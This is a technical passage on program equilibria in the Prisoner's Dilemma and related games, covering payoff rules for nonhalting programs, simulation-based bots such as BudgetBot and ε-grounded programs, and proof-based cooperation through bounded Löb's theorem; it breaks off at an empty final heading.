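A modeller can also treat a nonhalting program as having made some default move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows this and suggests defection as the default. This rule is well defined, but nobody could reliably run such a game, because telling a nonhalting program from a slow one would mean solving the halting problem. The rule becomes practical if the organiser stops every program after T steps and enters the default move for any that has not finished.

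When the default is defection, a program that does not stop lowers its opponent's payoff. A program that loops forever gets its player 4 against a program that always cooperates, and the cooperator gets 0. Under a cap of 1,000 steps, Slow Cooperator has the same effect, although its author meant to cooperate.

The tournament described in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* instead penalized the slow player. A program that ran for more than one second scored 0 for that game, and its opponent scored 3 if it returned a move, whether it cooperated or defected.

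### Paying zero for a program that never halts

Fortnow combines the time discount with the payoff rule for nonhalting programs. Fortnow and Santhanam later reused this payoff rule. Let a₁ and a₂ be the programs' moves, and let t₁ and t₂ be the numbers of steps the programs take. An output that is not a legal move counts as no output. There are four cases.

- If both programs output a move, player 1 gets δ^t₁ × u₁(a₁, a₂) and player 2 gets δ^t₂ × u₂(a₁, a₂).
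- If only player 1's program does, player 1 gets δ^t₁ times the highest payoff that a₁ could have earned against any move, and player 2 gets 0.
- If only player 2's program does, player 2 gets δ^t₂ times the highest payoff that a₂ could have earned, and player 1 gets 0.
- If neither does, both players get 0.

A payoff of zero for a program that never stops is consistent with discounting, because any payoff multiplied by δᵗ shrinks towards zero as t grows. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a program that takes 10¹⁴ steps has lost practically all of its payoff, so its player hardly cares whether it eventually halts.

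The table compares this rule, before discounting, with the two described above. "Looper" is a program that loops forever, and its payoff comes first.

| Rule | Mimic and Mimic | Looper and a program that always cooperates | Looper and a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonhalting counts as defecting | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Fortnow's rule | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Tournament rule | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

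Fortnow discounts each player's payoff only for their own program's running time, to avoid punishing one player for the other's slowness. Suppose player 1's program cooperates at once, while player 2's runs some other program q and then defects. Player 1 gets 0 if q halts and 3 if it doesn't, so computing player 1's payoff can require solving the halting problem, even though player 1's program finished immediately. Fortnow also allows a variant that discounts both payoffs by the longer running time. Player 1's payoff then shrinks as player 2's program keeps running, but a fast player is penalized for a slow opponent.

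### Programs that recognise each other or punish

In Fortnow's model, each program receives the text of both players' programs. The programs must be deterministic, though players may randomise when choosing which program to submit. To cooperate in the running example, both players submit an agreed program that works as follows.

1. Check whether the opponent's text is the agreed one. If it is, cooperate.
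2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program on the two texts actually submitted.
3. If the simulation outputs a move, play whatever gives the opponent the lowest payoff against that move.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is always to defect, so CliqueBot would do just as well without simulating anything. Simulation matters in games where the best punishment depends on the opponent's move.

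Two agreed programs match at the initial check and never start simulating, so they avoid the endless regress of two Mimics. If the check takes t steps, each player gets 3δᵗ.

| Steps taken by the check | Payoff from mutual cooperation, with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.999997 |
| 1 billion | 2.997 |
| 1 trillion | 1.10 |
| 2 trillion | 0.41 |

A player who defects immediately gets almost exactly 1. Cooperation beats this as long as 3δᵗ is greater than 1, which holds until t reaches about 1.1 trillion steps (the natural logarithm of 3, times 10¹²), longer than any plausible comparison of two texts would take.

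The check always succeeds when both players keep to the plan, but a player still does worse by submitting a program that cooperates without checking. That program has a different text, so the opponent's program simulates it, finds that it cooperates, and defects. The player loses 3 points and saves only 0.000003 by skipping the check. Defecting immediately is a better deviation, but it still loses about 2 points.

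A player whose program never halts gets 0 whatever the opponent does, so deviating to such a program gains nothing either. But it hurts the opponent, whose program waits forever for the simulation to finish and also earns 0. In the opponent's place, CliqueBot would have defected without waiting and earned almost 4.

Since the rule rewards a player whose program is the only one to halt, a deviator wants their own program to halt and the opponent's to hang. Fortnow's program prevents this because it simulates the deviator's program on the same inputs as the real run, and a deterministic program halts in both or in neither.

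If programs could toss coins while running, the simulation and the real run might come out differently. Suppose a deviator's program loops with probability q and otherwise defects. When the real run halts, the deviator earns 4 if the simulation loops and 1 if it halts. Ignoring the discount, the average is

(1 − q)(4q + 1 − q) = (1 − q)(1 + 3q),

which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at q = 1/3. This is too little to disturb mutual cooperation, but it would upset an agreement that gave one player only 1.2.

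Fortnow's program is more fragile than CliqueBot. If the two players' texts differ by a single space, both checks fail, each program simulates the other, and both players get 0. Two CliqueBots that differed by a space would get 1 each.

### The folk theorem

Fortnow generalises this construction into a folk theorem, a result showing that equilibria can support a wide range of payoffs. His theorem covers correlated play, in which a single random draw determines both players' moves, whereas Tennenholtz's covers only players who randomise independently.

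To see the difference, suppose two players want to meet. If both go to A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both go to B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. A shared coin toss would give each player 1.5 on average, whereas independent choices that treat the players equally give at most 0.75 each. (Correlation adds no new payoffs in the running example, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the opponent does.)

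The theorem needs a lower limit on what each player will accept. Fortnow uses the pure minimax payoff, where "pure" means that the punishing player chooses a single move instead of randomising:

- α₁ = min over a₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂)
- α₂ = min over a₁ of max over a₂ of u₂(a₁, a₂)

The printed definitions swap u₁ and u₂ by mistake. In the running example, both limits are 1.

The theorem applies to finite games with nonnegative payoffs in which each player's highest possible payoff is above that player's α. For any joint distribution over pairs of moves that gives each player an average payoff of at least their α, and for any ε > 0, there is a δ below 1 for which some Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff within ε of that average.

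The proof first moves a little probability, if necessary, onto the outcomes each player likes best, so that both averages exceed α by more than ε. This step has a gap because Fortnow's condition applies to each player's highest payoff separately, but the proof requires one distribution that raises both averages above their limits. Such a distribution may not exist in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

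Next, the proof rounds every probability to a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, with n large enough that neither average changes by more than ε/2. A function f then assigns a pair of moves to each string of n bits, so that each pair's share of the strings equals its rounded probability. One bit is enough for the meeting game, where 0 can mean that both players go to A and 1 that both go to B.

Each player draws a random string of n bits and writes it into the agreed program before submitting it. When the programs recognise each other, each reads the other's string and combines it with its own by "exclusive or", which gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. Each program then plays its part of the pair that f assigns to the result. If player 1 has written 0 and player 2 has written 1, the result is 1 and they meet at B.

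If player 2 cheats by always writing 1, it gains nothing, because the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Player 1's bit is random, and the running time does not depend on the string.

If player 2 submits any other program that halts, including one that skips the check to save time, player 1's program simulates it and holds player 2 to at most α₂. If player 2's program never halts, player 2 gets 0, which cannot exceed α₂ because payoffs are nonnegative.

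We choose δ close enough to 1 to keep the loss from discounting below ε/2, which is possible because the agreed programs take a fixed number of steps. Rounding and discounting together then reduce payoffs by at most ε, so both players stay above their limits, and any program that departs from the agreed one does worse.

The agreed programs punish more severely than α suggests, because they choose the punishment after learning the deviator's move. In Matching Pennies with a payoff of 2 for the winner and 0 for the loser, a player can win against any single known move, so α is 2 for both players. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, the player averages 1. Against Fortnow's program, a deviator always loses and gets 0. The theorem as stated excludes this game, since nobody can get more than 2, but its programs still support an even split of the wins that gives each player almost 1. The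 programs limit a deviating player 2 to the max over a₂ of the min over a₁ of u₂(a₁, a₂), which also equals 1 in the running example.

### An equilibrium in the largest-integer game

Reacting to the deviator's move matters even more when there are infinitely many possible moves. In the Largest Integer game, the player who names the larger number wins 100, and in a tie each player gets 50. The game has no ordinary equilibrium, and text comparison alone does not create one. A CliqueBot-style program would have to fix its punishing number in advance, so a deviator could name a larger one.

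Fortnow's program outputs 1 if the opponent's text matches the agreed program. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and outputs the opponent's number plus 1. Two such programs tie and earn slightly less than 50 each. A player who submits a different program gets 0, because either the other program outputs a larger number or the player's own program never halts. In Fortnow and Santhanam's version, where the programs cannot read each other, both payoffs are 0, so being able to read the opponent's code raises each player's payoff by about 50 in this game.

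### A player who can only save time

The folk theorem requires that each player can possibly get more than α. Fortnow shows why with the following game.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3, which they could get by playing (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half. With the agreed programs, player 1 spends perhaps a million steps on the check, which reduces its payoff to 1 minus a millionth. A program that plays U at once avoids nearly all of that reduction, and player 2's program cannot punish it, because U gives player 1 a payoff of 1 against either move.

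Player 1's program must therefore play U or D immediately, without reading player 2's text. For player 2 to average 3 while playing R, player 1 must play U with probability 2/3. But then player 2 can safely switch to L, which raises its average payoff to 5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3, or about 3.67, so no equilibrium gives payoffs close to 1 and 3.

The agreed programs are not an exact Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can gain about a millionth by deviating. Player 2 can gain nothing, so the pair is still an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about a millionth.

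### Which conclusions depend on the zero

Suppose we drop the discount by setting δ = 1, but still give a payoff of 0 to a program that never halts. The agreed programs recognise each other as before, and deviators face the same punishments. Mutual cooperation, the folk theorem's construction and the tie in the Largest Integer game all remain. The counterexample disappears, because player 1 no longer avoids any discount by playing U immediately. The zero payoff deals with nonhalting programs in Fortnow's model, and the discount mainly provides a reason for choosing zero.

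Replacing the zero with a default move can change the results. A deviator's program that never halts also keeps the agreed program from halting, so both players are assigned the default move. In the running example, if the default is defection, the deviator gets 1 and cooperation remains an equilibrium. If the default is cooperation, the deviator gets 3 with no deduction for time, slightly more than the agreed program earns. The deviator also gains in the Largest Integer game if both nonhalting programs count as naming the same number, because it then gets the full 50.

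Because a program that never halts pays zero, shifting the other payoffs also matters. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs normally changes nothing in game theory. But if we subtract 4 from every payoff in the running example, mutual cooperation pays −1 and a program that never halts still pays 0, so a player would rather never halt than cooperate. If we add 5 instead, mutual cooperation pays 8 and mutual defection 6, and cooperation stops being worth the check after about 288 billion steps rather than 1.1 trillion. Fortnow and Santhanam mention that a model could rank combinations of outcome and time instead of using numerical payoffs, but they judge this very cumbersome.

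A modeller therefore has to decide what a payoff of zero represents. In a chess example, Fortnow assigns 100 to a win, 50 to a draw and 1 to a loss, so that losing is better than playing forever. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², even a certain win is worth less than resigning immediately if finding it takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps. Fortnow argues, but does not prove, that players in such a game would search a few moves ahead and then estimate the position, much as people and chess programs do.

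The payoff to a player whose program halts alone can also affect whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise loops forever. Under Fortnow's rule, a player who switches to defection halts alone and gets almost 4, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Fortnow also considers a rule that pays a lone halting player the lowest payoff their move could have earned. A player who deviates then gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Fortnow's theorem holds under either rule because the agreed program halts whenever the deviator's does.

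## Simulating the opponent within a step budget

The most direct way to learn an opponent's move is to run its program. Mimic does this without a limit, so two Mimics playing each other never move. Counting steps shows that the same is true of any two programs that simulate each other in full.

Suppose program 1 takes t₁ steps to choose its move against program 2, and program 2 takes t₂ steps against program 1. If program 1 runs program 2 to completion, it spends at least one step on every step it simulates and at least one more on its own move, so t₁ ≥ t₂ + 1. If program 2 also runs program 1 to completion, t₂ ≥ t₁ + 1. Together these give t₁ ≥ t₁ + 2, which no finite number satisfies. Two deterministic programs therefore cannot each run the other to completion and still move. Faster computers don't help, because every step one program adds is another step the other must simulate.

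Giving every program the same time limit causes a similar difficulty. If every program must move within 1,000 steps, an author can write one that always takes exactly 1,000, and no opponent can simulate it to the end and still have time to act on the result. Simulating one step also tends to take more than one step. If it takes ten, a program can simulate at most the first 100 steps of its opponent's run within the limit.

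The inequality assumes that both programs always simulate and never stop early. A program with a step budget stops early, so it needs a fallback action. Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, described below, instead skips the simulation at random.

### Choosing the fallback action

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs the opponent's program on BudgetBot's own text for up to one second and copies the resulting move. If no move appears in time, it defects. This report compares it with TrustingBot, which is the same except that it cooperates if no move appears in time, and limits both to 1,000 simulated steps instead of one second. The payoffs below are calculations for the running example, not results from the post. Each goes to the player who submits the program on the left.

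| Program submitted | Against BudgetBot | Against TrustingBot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Cooperator | 3 | 3 |
| Slow Cooperator | 0 | 3 |
| Slow Defector | 1 | 4 |
| BudgetBot | 1 | 4 |
| TrustingBot | 0 | 3 |

As in the earlier comparison, only the suspicious fallback deters Slow Defector, but it also punishes Slow Cooperator. This doesn't hurt BudgetBot's player, who gets 4 by defecting against a slow cooperator. A suspicious fallback becomes a disadvantage when the opponent simulates too.

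When two BudgetBots meet, each starts a 1,000-step simulation of the other. The simulated copy starts its own 1,000-step simulation a moment later, and so on. The outermost limit expires first, before any copy has produced a move, so both real programs time out and defect. Two TrustingBots time out in the same way and cooperate. In both cases, the simulation gives the program no information about its opponent.

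When two programs have unequal budgets, the one with the smaller budget effectively moves first. If one program can simulate 400 steps and the other 1,000, the first times out and plays its fallback just after step 400, early enough for the second to observe that move and copy it.

Therefore, no two programs of this kind can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, whatever their budgets. At least one must time out against the other. If its fallback is to cooperate, the other player can submit a slow program that defects and earn 4. If its fallback is to defect, the two programs were not both cooperating.

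A larger budget does little to deter slow defectors, because delay barely reduces their payoff. At Fortnow's suggested discount factor of about 1 − 10⁻¹² per step, waiting 1,000 steps reduces a payoff of 4 by four billionths of a point. A defector would have to wait about 288 billion steps before its payoff fell from 4 to 3.

A designer could also randomise the fallback. If the inspector cooperates with probability q after a timeout, Slow Defector earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average and Slow Cooperator earns 3q. If q is at most 2/3, Slow Defector earns no more than the 3 that Fast Cooperator gets. Increasing q from 0 to 2/3 raises Slow Cooperator's payoff from 0 to 2. Slow Defector earns 1 more than Slow Cooperator at every q.

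### The incentive to be fast

A suspicious fallback gives someone writing a cooperative program a reason to remove needless delays. If they don't know the budget, it is safest to make the program as fast as possible.

But the quickest cooperative program cooperates without inspecting its opponent. It cannot punish defection, so a player who expects to meet it should defect and get a payoff of 4. A program can make its cooperation conditional only by checking its opponent, which takes time. A suspicious fallback therefore discourages the programs that could sustain cooperation, as well as the slow defectors it is meant to deter.

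A fast program can still be hard to read. A simulator can easily handle tangled code that outputs its move at step 10, but a long counting loop may be easier than that code for an inspector that analyses the program's text. Such an inspector also needs a fallback action in case its search for a proof fails.

### Forum proposals for cutting the chain short

BudgetBot appears in the post as a counterexample. The post mainly proposes avoiding nested simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it will not exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. The first test runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates. This takes very little time, but an exploiter can detect the test by running its own opponent with no program as input. The program that always cooperates ignores its input and runs normally, while a program that tries to run its input produces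 an error. The exploiter can then cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

In the second proposal, the inspector edits the opponent's code, replacing every call that runs the inspector against the opponent with "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited program can still defect, and cooperates if it can't. The edit removes the circularity, but two such inspectors still defect against each other. Neither contains the kind of call that the edit replaces, so neither can verify that the other won't defect.

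Another weakness is that the inspector can misjudge BudgetBot. In the edited version of BudgetBot, the simulation instantly returns "cooperate" and the timeout never occurs, so the inspector certifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. In the real game, BudgetBot has to run the inspector, and it defects if that takes more than a second. In the running example, the inspector would then get 0 and BudgetBot 4, even though BudgetBot's author did not intend to exploit anyone.

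A comment under *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each program a supply of "gas", a number of steps it must share with any simulation it starts. Suppose two copies of a program start with 1,000 steps each and keep 100 at each level. The first simulation gets 900 steps, the one inside it gets 800, and so on, until one has too few to simulate anything. If that one cooperates, the program simulating it cooperates in response, and so does each program above. This works better than BudgetBot's timer because the innermost program runs out first, leaving the programs above it enough steps to respond to its answer.

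A program has to know how much gas it has in order to share it, and an opponent can exploit this by defecting when it has the full 1,000 steps and cooperating when it has fewer. Every simulation of it then cooperates, while the real program defects and earns 4. To prevent this, the length of the chain has to be unpredictable, so that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game.

### Ending the chain at random

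Oesterheld achieves this with a biased coin. The ε-grounded program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own text and copies the move. (This ε is a probability that the programmer chooses, unrelated to the ε in "ε-Nash equilibrium".)

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Eventually some copy cooperates without running its opponent, and every copy above it returns the same move. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, even if their texts differ or they use different values of ε. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the unconditional cooperation as the opening move. Here, however, the rounds are simulated, and each player makes only one real move.

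*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* models the coin as a random string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/32, the program can read five bits and cooperate outright for one of the 32 possible combinations. A simulated copy also receives random bits, so its input doesn't reveal that it is in a simulation.

How small must ε be to deter defection? The following calculation is for the running example and does not come from Oesterheld. A player's payoff there is 3 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 if the player defects. Suppose player 2 submits any program that halts and cooperates with probability x against the ε-grounded program. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and player 2's average payoff is

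(1 − x) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)x] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

If ε is below 2/3, player 2's expected payoff rises with x, so player 2 does best by cooperating for certain and earns 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, player 2 earns 3 whatever x is, and if ε is above 2/3, player 2 does best by defecting. Two ε-grounded programs with ε at most 2/3 are therefore in equilibrium, provided that computation doesn't reduce the players' payoffs.

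Hanging on purpose does not help player 2 under Fortnow's payoff rule. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.15. One that hangs 30% of the time and otherwise defects earns about 1.40, which is still far below 3.

Only one of the two programs needs to randomize. If an ε-grounded program meets Mimic, the chain of simulations ends when one of the ε-grounded copies cooperates without simulating its opponent, and both real programs then cooperate. The chain is roughly twice as long on average as when both programs are ε-grounded, because Mimic's copies never end it.

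Even a tiny penalty or discount for computation breaks the exact equilibrium, because a player does slightly better by switching to a program that always cooperates. The same is true of other programs that work out the opponent's move and then copy it. Filan raised a related worry with Oesterheld, that it seems wasteful to cooperate with a program that would cooperate regardless.

Oesterheld replied that a player may have drawn such a program at random from a hierarchy. Level 0 always cooperates. Level 1 runs the opponent against level 0 and copies its move, level 2 runs the opponent against level 1, and so on. An opponent facing level 0 has no way to distinguish the real game from a simulation run by level 1. In the running example, defecting gains 1 if the real program is level 0 and loses 3 if it is level 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice as long as level 1 is at least a third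 as likely as level 0, and the same ratio applies between higher levels. (The ratio is calculated here from Oesterheld's description.) If each level is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it, the condition is again that ε is at most 2/3. The player randomises only once, before submitting a program, and every program in the hierarchy is deterministic.

### Putting a cap on the chain

Each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε nested calls on average. The chain exceeds N nested calls with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ⁺¹. A smaller ε lowers a defector's payoff but makes the chain longer on average.

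| ε | What a program that always defects earns | Average nested calls | Chance of more than 90 nested calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1 | practically zero |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 4 | about 1 in 700 million |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 19 | 0.94% |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 99 | 40% |

The chain of nested calls has no maximum length, so a program with a step budget still needs a fallback action. Suppose ε is 0.05 and each player's budget covers 90 nested calls. If both programs defect after a timeout, each does so 0.94% of the time, and their average payoffs fall from 3 to about 2.98. A player could recover the missing 0.02 by submitting a program that cooperates immediately. No other program gains more than that, so the pair is only approximately in equilibrium. If both programs cooperate after a timeout, they get the full 3 from each other, but a program that runs until its opponent times out and then defects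 earns 4 against either. Defecting after a timeout is the better fallback because it removes that opportunity and lowers the average payoff by only 0.02.

These calculations also cast doubt on the claim in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* that BudgetBot times out as readily against the ε-grounded program as against the post's own inspector. Only every other copy in the chain of nested calls can end it, but with ε = 0.05 the chance of more than about 180 calls is still around 1%. If one second is enough for several hundred calls, timeouts will be rare.

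Counting calls can understate the running time, because simulating one step may take more than one step. If each layer of simulation adds 10% to the running time, a step of the ninetieth nested call takes more than 5,000 times as long as a step of the original program. If simulating one step takes r steps, the average running time is finite only when r(1 − ε) is less than 1. With ε = 0.05, overhead above about 5% per layer makes the average infinite, even though the program still halts with probability 1. A programmer can avoid this overhead by calling the opponent's program directly as a function, as the forum post's Python code does, but can't stop the opponent from using a slower method.

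Filan found it wasteful for the programs to go through the same exchange many times before anything happens. Oesterheld suggested that a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, could recognise the pattern. It could draw the length of the chain at random in one go and then apply each program's reaction to the move at the bottom. For two ε-grounded programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every reaction is to copy the previous move, so the compiler could replace the whole computation with "cooperate". This would work only for patterns the compiler's designer had anticipated.

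### When one simulation is not enough

The ε-grounded program can start at most one simulation. This rules out strategies such as grim trigger, which needs the whole history of play, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which depends on both players' last moves. This limit also causes problems in three-player games, where a program may need to simulate both opponents.

The obvious extension is to cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise run both opponents. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) others on average, which is more than one when ε is below ½. Cooper and colleagues show that such a program may never halt. If h is the probability that it halts, then

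h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because it either stops at once or needs both simulations to halt. The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues prove that the smaller one is an upper limit when ε is below ½. With ε = 0.05, the program halts only about 5% of the time. A comment in another forum discussion, *reformalizing pd*, gives the same warning for two players. A program that always begins by simulating its opponent twice falls into an endless binary tree, even against its own copy.

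Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations end together. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its "time step" T is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, then T is 3. The program runs every player's program, including its own, with the first three numbers removed, then with two removed, then with one removed. Those runs have time steps of 0, 1 and 2, and they give the program a three-round history to respond to. A program at time step 0 makes an opening move without simulating anyone.

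Every simulation has a lower time step than the program that started it, so no chain of simulations can be more than T calls deep. Some number in the sequence will eventually fall below ε, so the programs halt with probability 1 for any number of players, even if the players choose different positive values of ε. In that case, the proof uses the smallest ε to measure time steps, since every program stops simulating when a number falls below it.

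Halting is also fairly robust to one player submitting a different kind of program. Apart from some technical conditions, that program must start only finitely many simulations itself, must not run itself against the real opponents, and must remove at most a fixed number c of random numbers before passing on the sequence. The proof relies on the certainty that c + 1 consecutive numbers below ε will eventually turn up. But with ε = 0.05 and c = 3, the chance that any given block of four numbers are all below ε is one in 160,000, so the guarantee is of little use to someone with a step budget.

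### Why the calls multiply and how storage helps

A program can halt with probability 1 and still have an infinite average running time. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens when at least two of the programs have ε below ½. Every program with ε below 1 then has an infinite average running time, even one with ε = 0.9, because it still has a one-in-ten chance of starting the others.

A program at time step t runs both itself and the other program with one number removed from the sequence. Each of those runs sets off at least as many calls as the original program would make at time step t − 1, so the total number of calls at least doubles with every extra time step. Each further time step is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. If ε is below ½, the number of calls grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average number of calls is infinite.

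The actual growth is even faster, because a program also runs every player's program at all earlier time steps. With two players and the same ε, a program at time step T makes 3ᵀ − 1 calls in total (counted from the published algorithm, not stated in the paper). Most of these calls repeat earlier ones with the same inputs.

| Time step T | Total calls | Different calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
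| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 40 |

With ε = 0.05, T is 20 or more in about 36% of games, so very long running times are common. A budget of a million calls would run out in about half of all games.

How much this matters depends on how running time reduces payoffs. If each step subtracts a fixed amount, an infinite average running time makes the expected payoff minus infinity. A time discount can at worst reduce a positive payoff to zero. But with Fortnow's suggested discount, about a quarter of games would run long enough to lose more than 90% of the payoff, even if each call took only one step.

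The remedy is memoization, which means storing the result of each call and looking it up when the same call recurs. With n players there are at most nT different calls, so two players with ε = 0.05 need only about 38 on average. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is then finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value any player uses. The result assumes that each program can compute its response to a history of t rounds in time polynomial in t, that comparing a random number with ε takes no time, and that all the programs follow the scheme. An opponent that kept changing the inputs to its simulations would leave few repeated calls to look up.

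The halting and running-time results hold whether the players share one random sequence or each have their own. A shared sequence gives the programs the same simulated history, which makes punishments easier to coordinate. Without a trusted source of shared random numbers, each player could write a random seed into its program. The programs could then combine the seeds by "exclusive or", as in Fortnow's folk theorem, and expand the result into a longer sequence.

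Cooper and colleagues note that a finite seed implies a maximum time step. A program at the maximum must be in the real game, since no simulation can have that time step, so it can safely defect. This is a milder form of the gas proposal's weakness. With ε = 0.05 and a maximum of 90, the real program reaches the maximum in about 1% of games, so defecting there would raise its average payoff in the running example by only about 0.01. The gain shrinks towards zero as the maximum rises, and Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, working out all the possible sequences would take a player too much computation to be worthwhile.

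## Searching for a proof about the opponent within a length limit

Two programs may each be able to prove what the other will do, even though they cannot each run the other to completion. A proof can deal with Slow Defector's counting loop in a few lines because it does not have to repeat the run it describes. A full record of a run also proves the resulting move, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, so a proof search with a large enough length limit can find anything a simulation can.

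The search needs a formal system, meaning a language, axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can describe programs because we can code any program's text as a number and its run as a calculation. The inspector goes through every string of at most k symbols, where k is the proof budget, and checks whether it proves the statement in question. There are finitely many such strings, so the search ends whatever the opponent's code contains.

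Searching for a proof may take a very long time. If the alphabet has 50 symbols and checking a string takes one step, trying every string of up to seven symbols takes about 800 billion steps. Fortnow's suggested discount would then reduce a payoff of 3 to about 1.35, and each further symbol multiplies the work by 50. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the outcome, so a programmer could put the right proof first and the search would end in a fraction of a second. This helps only when a proof exists, because a failed search must still reject every string. They conjecture that a version with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer. Their theorems concern which proofs exist within k symbols and do not account for the time needed to find them.

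### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues study two programs that differ in what they search for and in their fallback action.

- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.
- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

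Soundness, the property that a formal system proves only true statements, protects DupocBot from exploitation. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with a defector and its player never gets 0. By the same reasoning, CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, though a defector can exploit it if k is too small for the proof of defection.

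Against a program that always defects, the statement "my opponent cooperates" is false, so soundness also ensures that it has no proof of any length, and both players get 1 at every k. Against a program that always cooperates, DupocBot cooperates if k is large enough for the proof. With a smaller k, it defects and gets 4.

A player facing DupocBot can get at most 3, because getting 4 would require defecting while DupocBot cooperates. So if two DupocBots cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium, as long as computation is free.

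### Why two DupocBots cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other once k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This circularity makes it look as if both searches must run out, just as two BudgetBots time out and defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the DupocBots would do, around 95% predicted defection.

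The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □p means "p has a proof". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □p → p, meaning "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated this with a cure that works if and only if the patient believes it will work. Smullyan argued that, by Löb's theorem, the cure is bound to work.

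Barasz and colleagues first applied the theorem to FairBot, a program with no length limit that cooperates if Peano Arithmetic contains any proof that its opponent cooperates. Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates with another, and B the statement that the other cooperates back. From the two programs' code, Peano Arithmetic can prove □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each, so Peano Arithmetic also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, it then proves "A and B", so both FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this proof to Vladimir Slepnev.

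No computer can run FairBot, because its search through all proofs never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues remarked that a version with a length limit would behave the same way if the limit were large enough. Critch (2016) proved the theorem needed for this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

Write □[n]p for "p has a proof of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the number of digits in k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

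□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that two DupocBots with budget k cooperate, and f(k) is k. The condition holds because DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of cooperation within k symbols. The proof of the theorem for this case runs as follows.

1. Choose a length g that is far below k but well above the number of digits in k. A standard method for making sentences refer to themselves gives us a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then the DupocBots cooperate".
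2. Suppose Ψ has such a proof. The system can check it, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that the DupocBots cooperate. It is longer than g symbols, but still shorter than k if k is large.
3. Both DupocBots find a proof of that length, so both cooperate.
4. We have now shown that if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, the DupocBots cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ means, so we have proved Ψ.
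5. This proof of Ψ is almost the same for every large k, and grows only because it has to contain the number k. For large enough k, it fits within g symbols. Ψ therefore has a proof of at most g symbols, and the DupocBots cooperate.

The regress disappears because the proof can describe the search without reproducing it. "A proof exists" is a short statement however long the proof is. One million takes 20 binary digits to write and one billion takes 30, so multiplying the budget by a thousand adds only ten digits to the argument each time the number appears.

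The argument also works when the programs choose partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. With q = 0.9 and a large enough budget, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### What is known about the threshold

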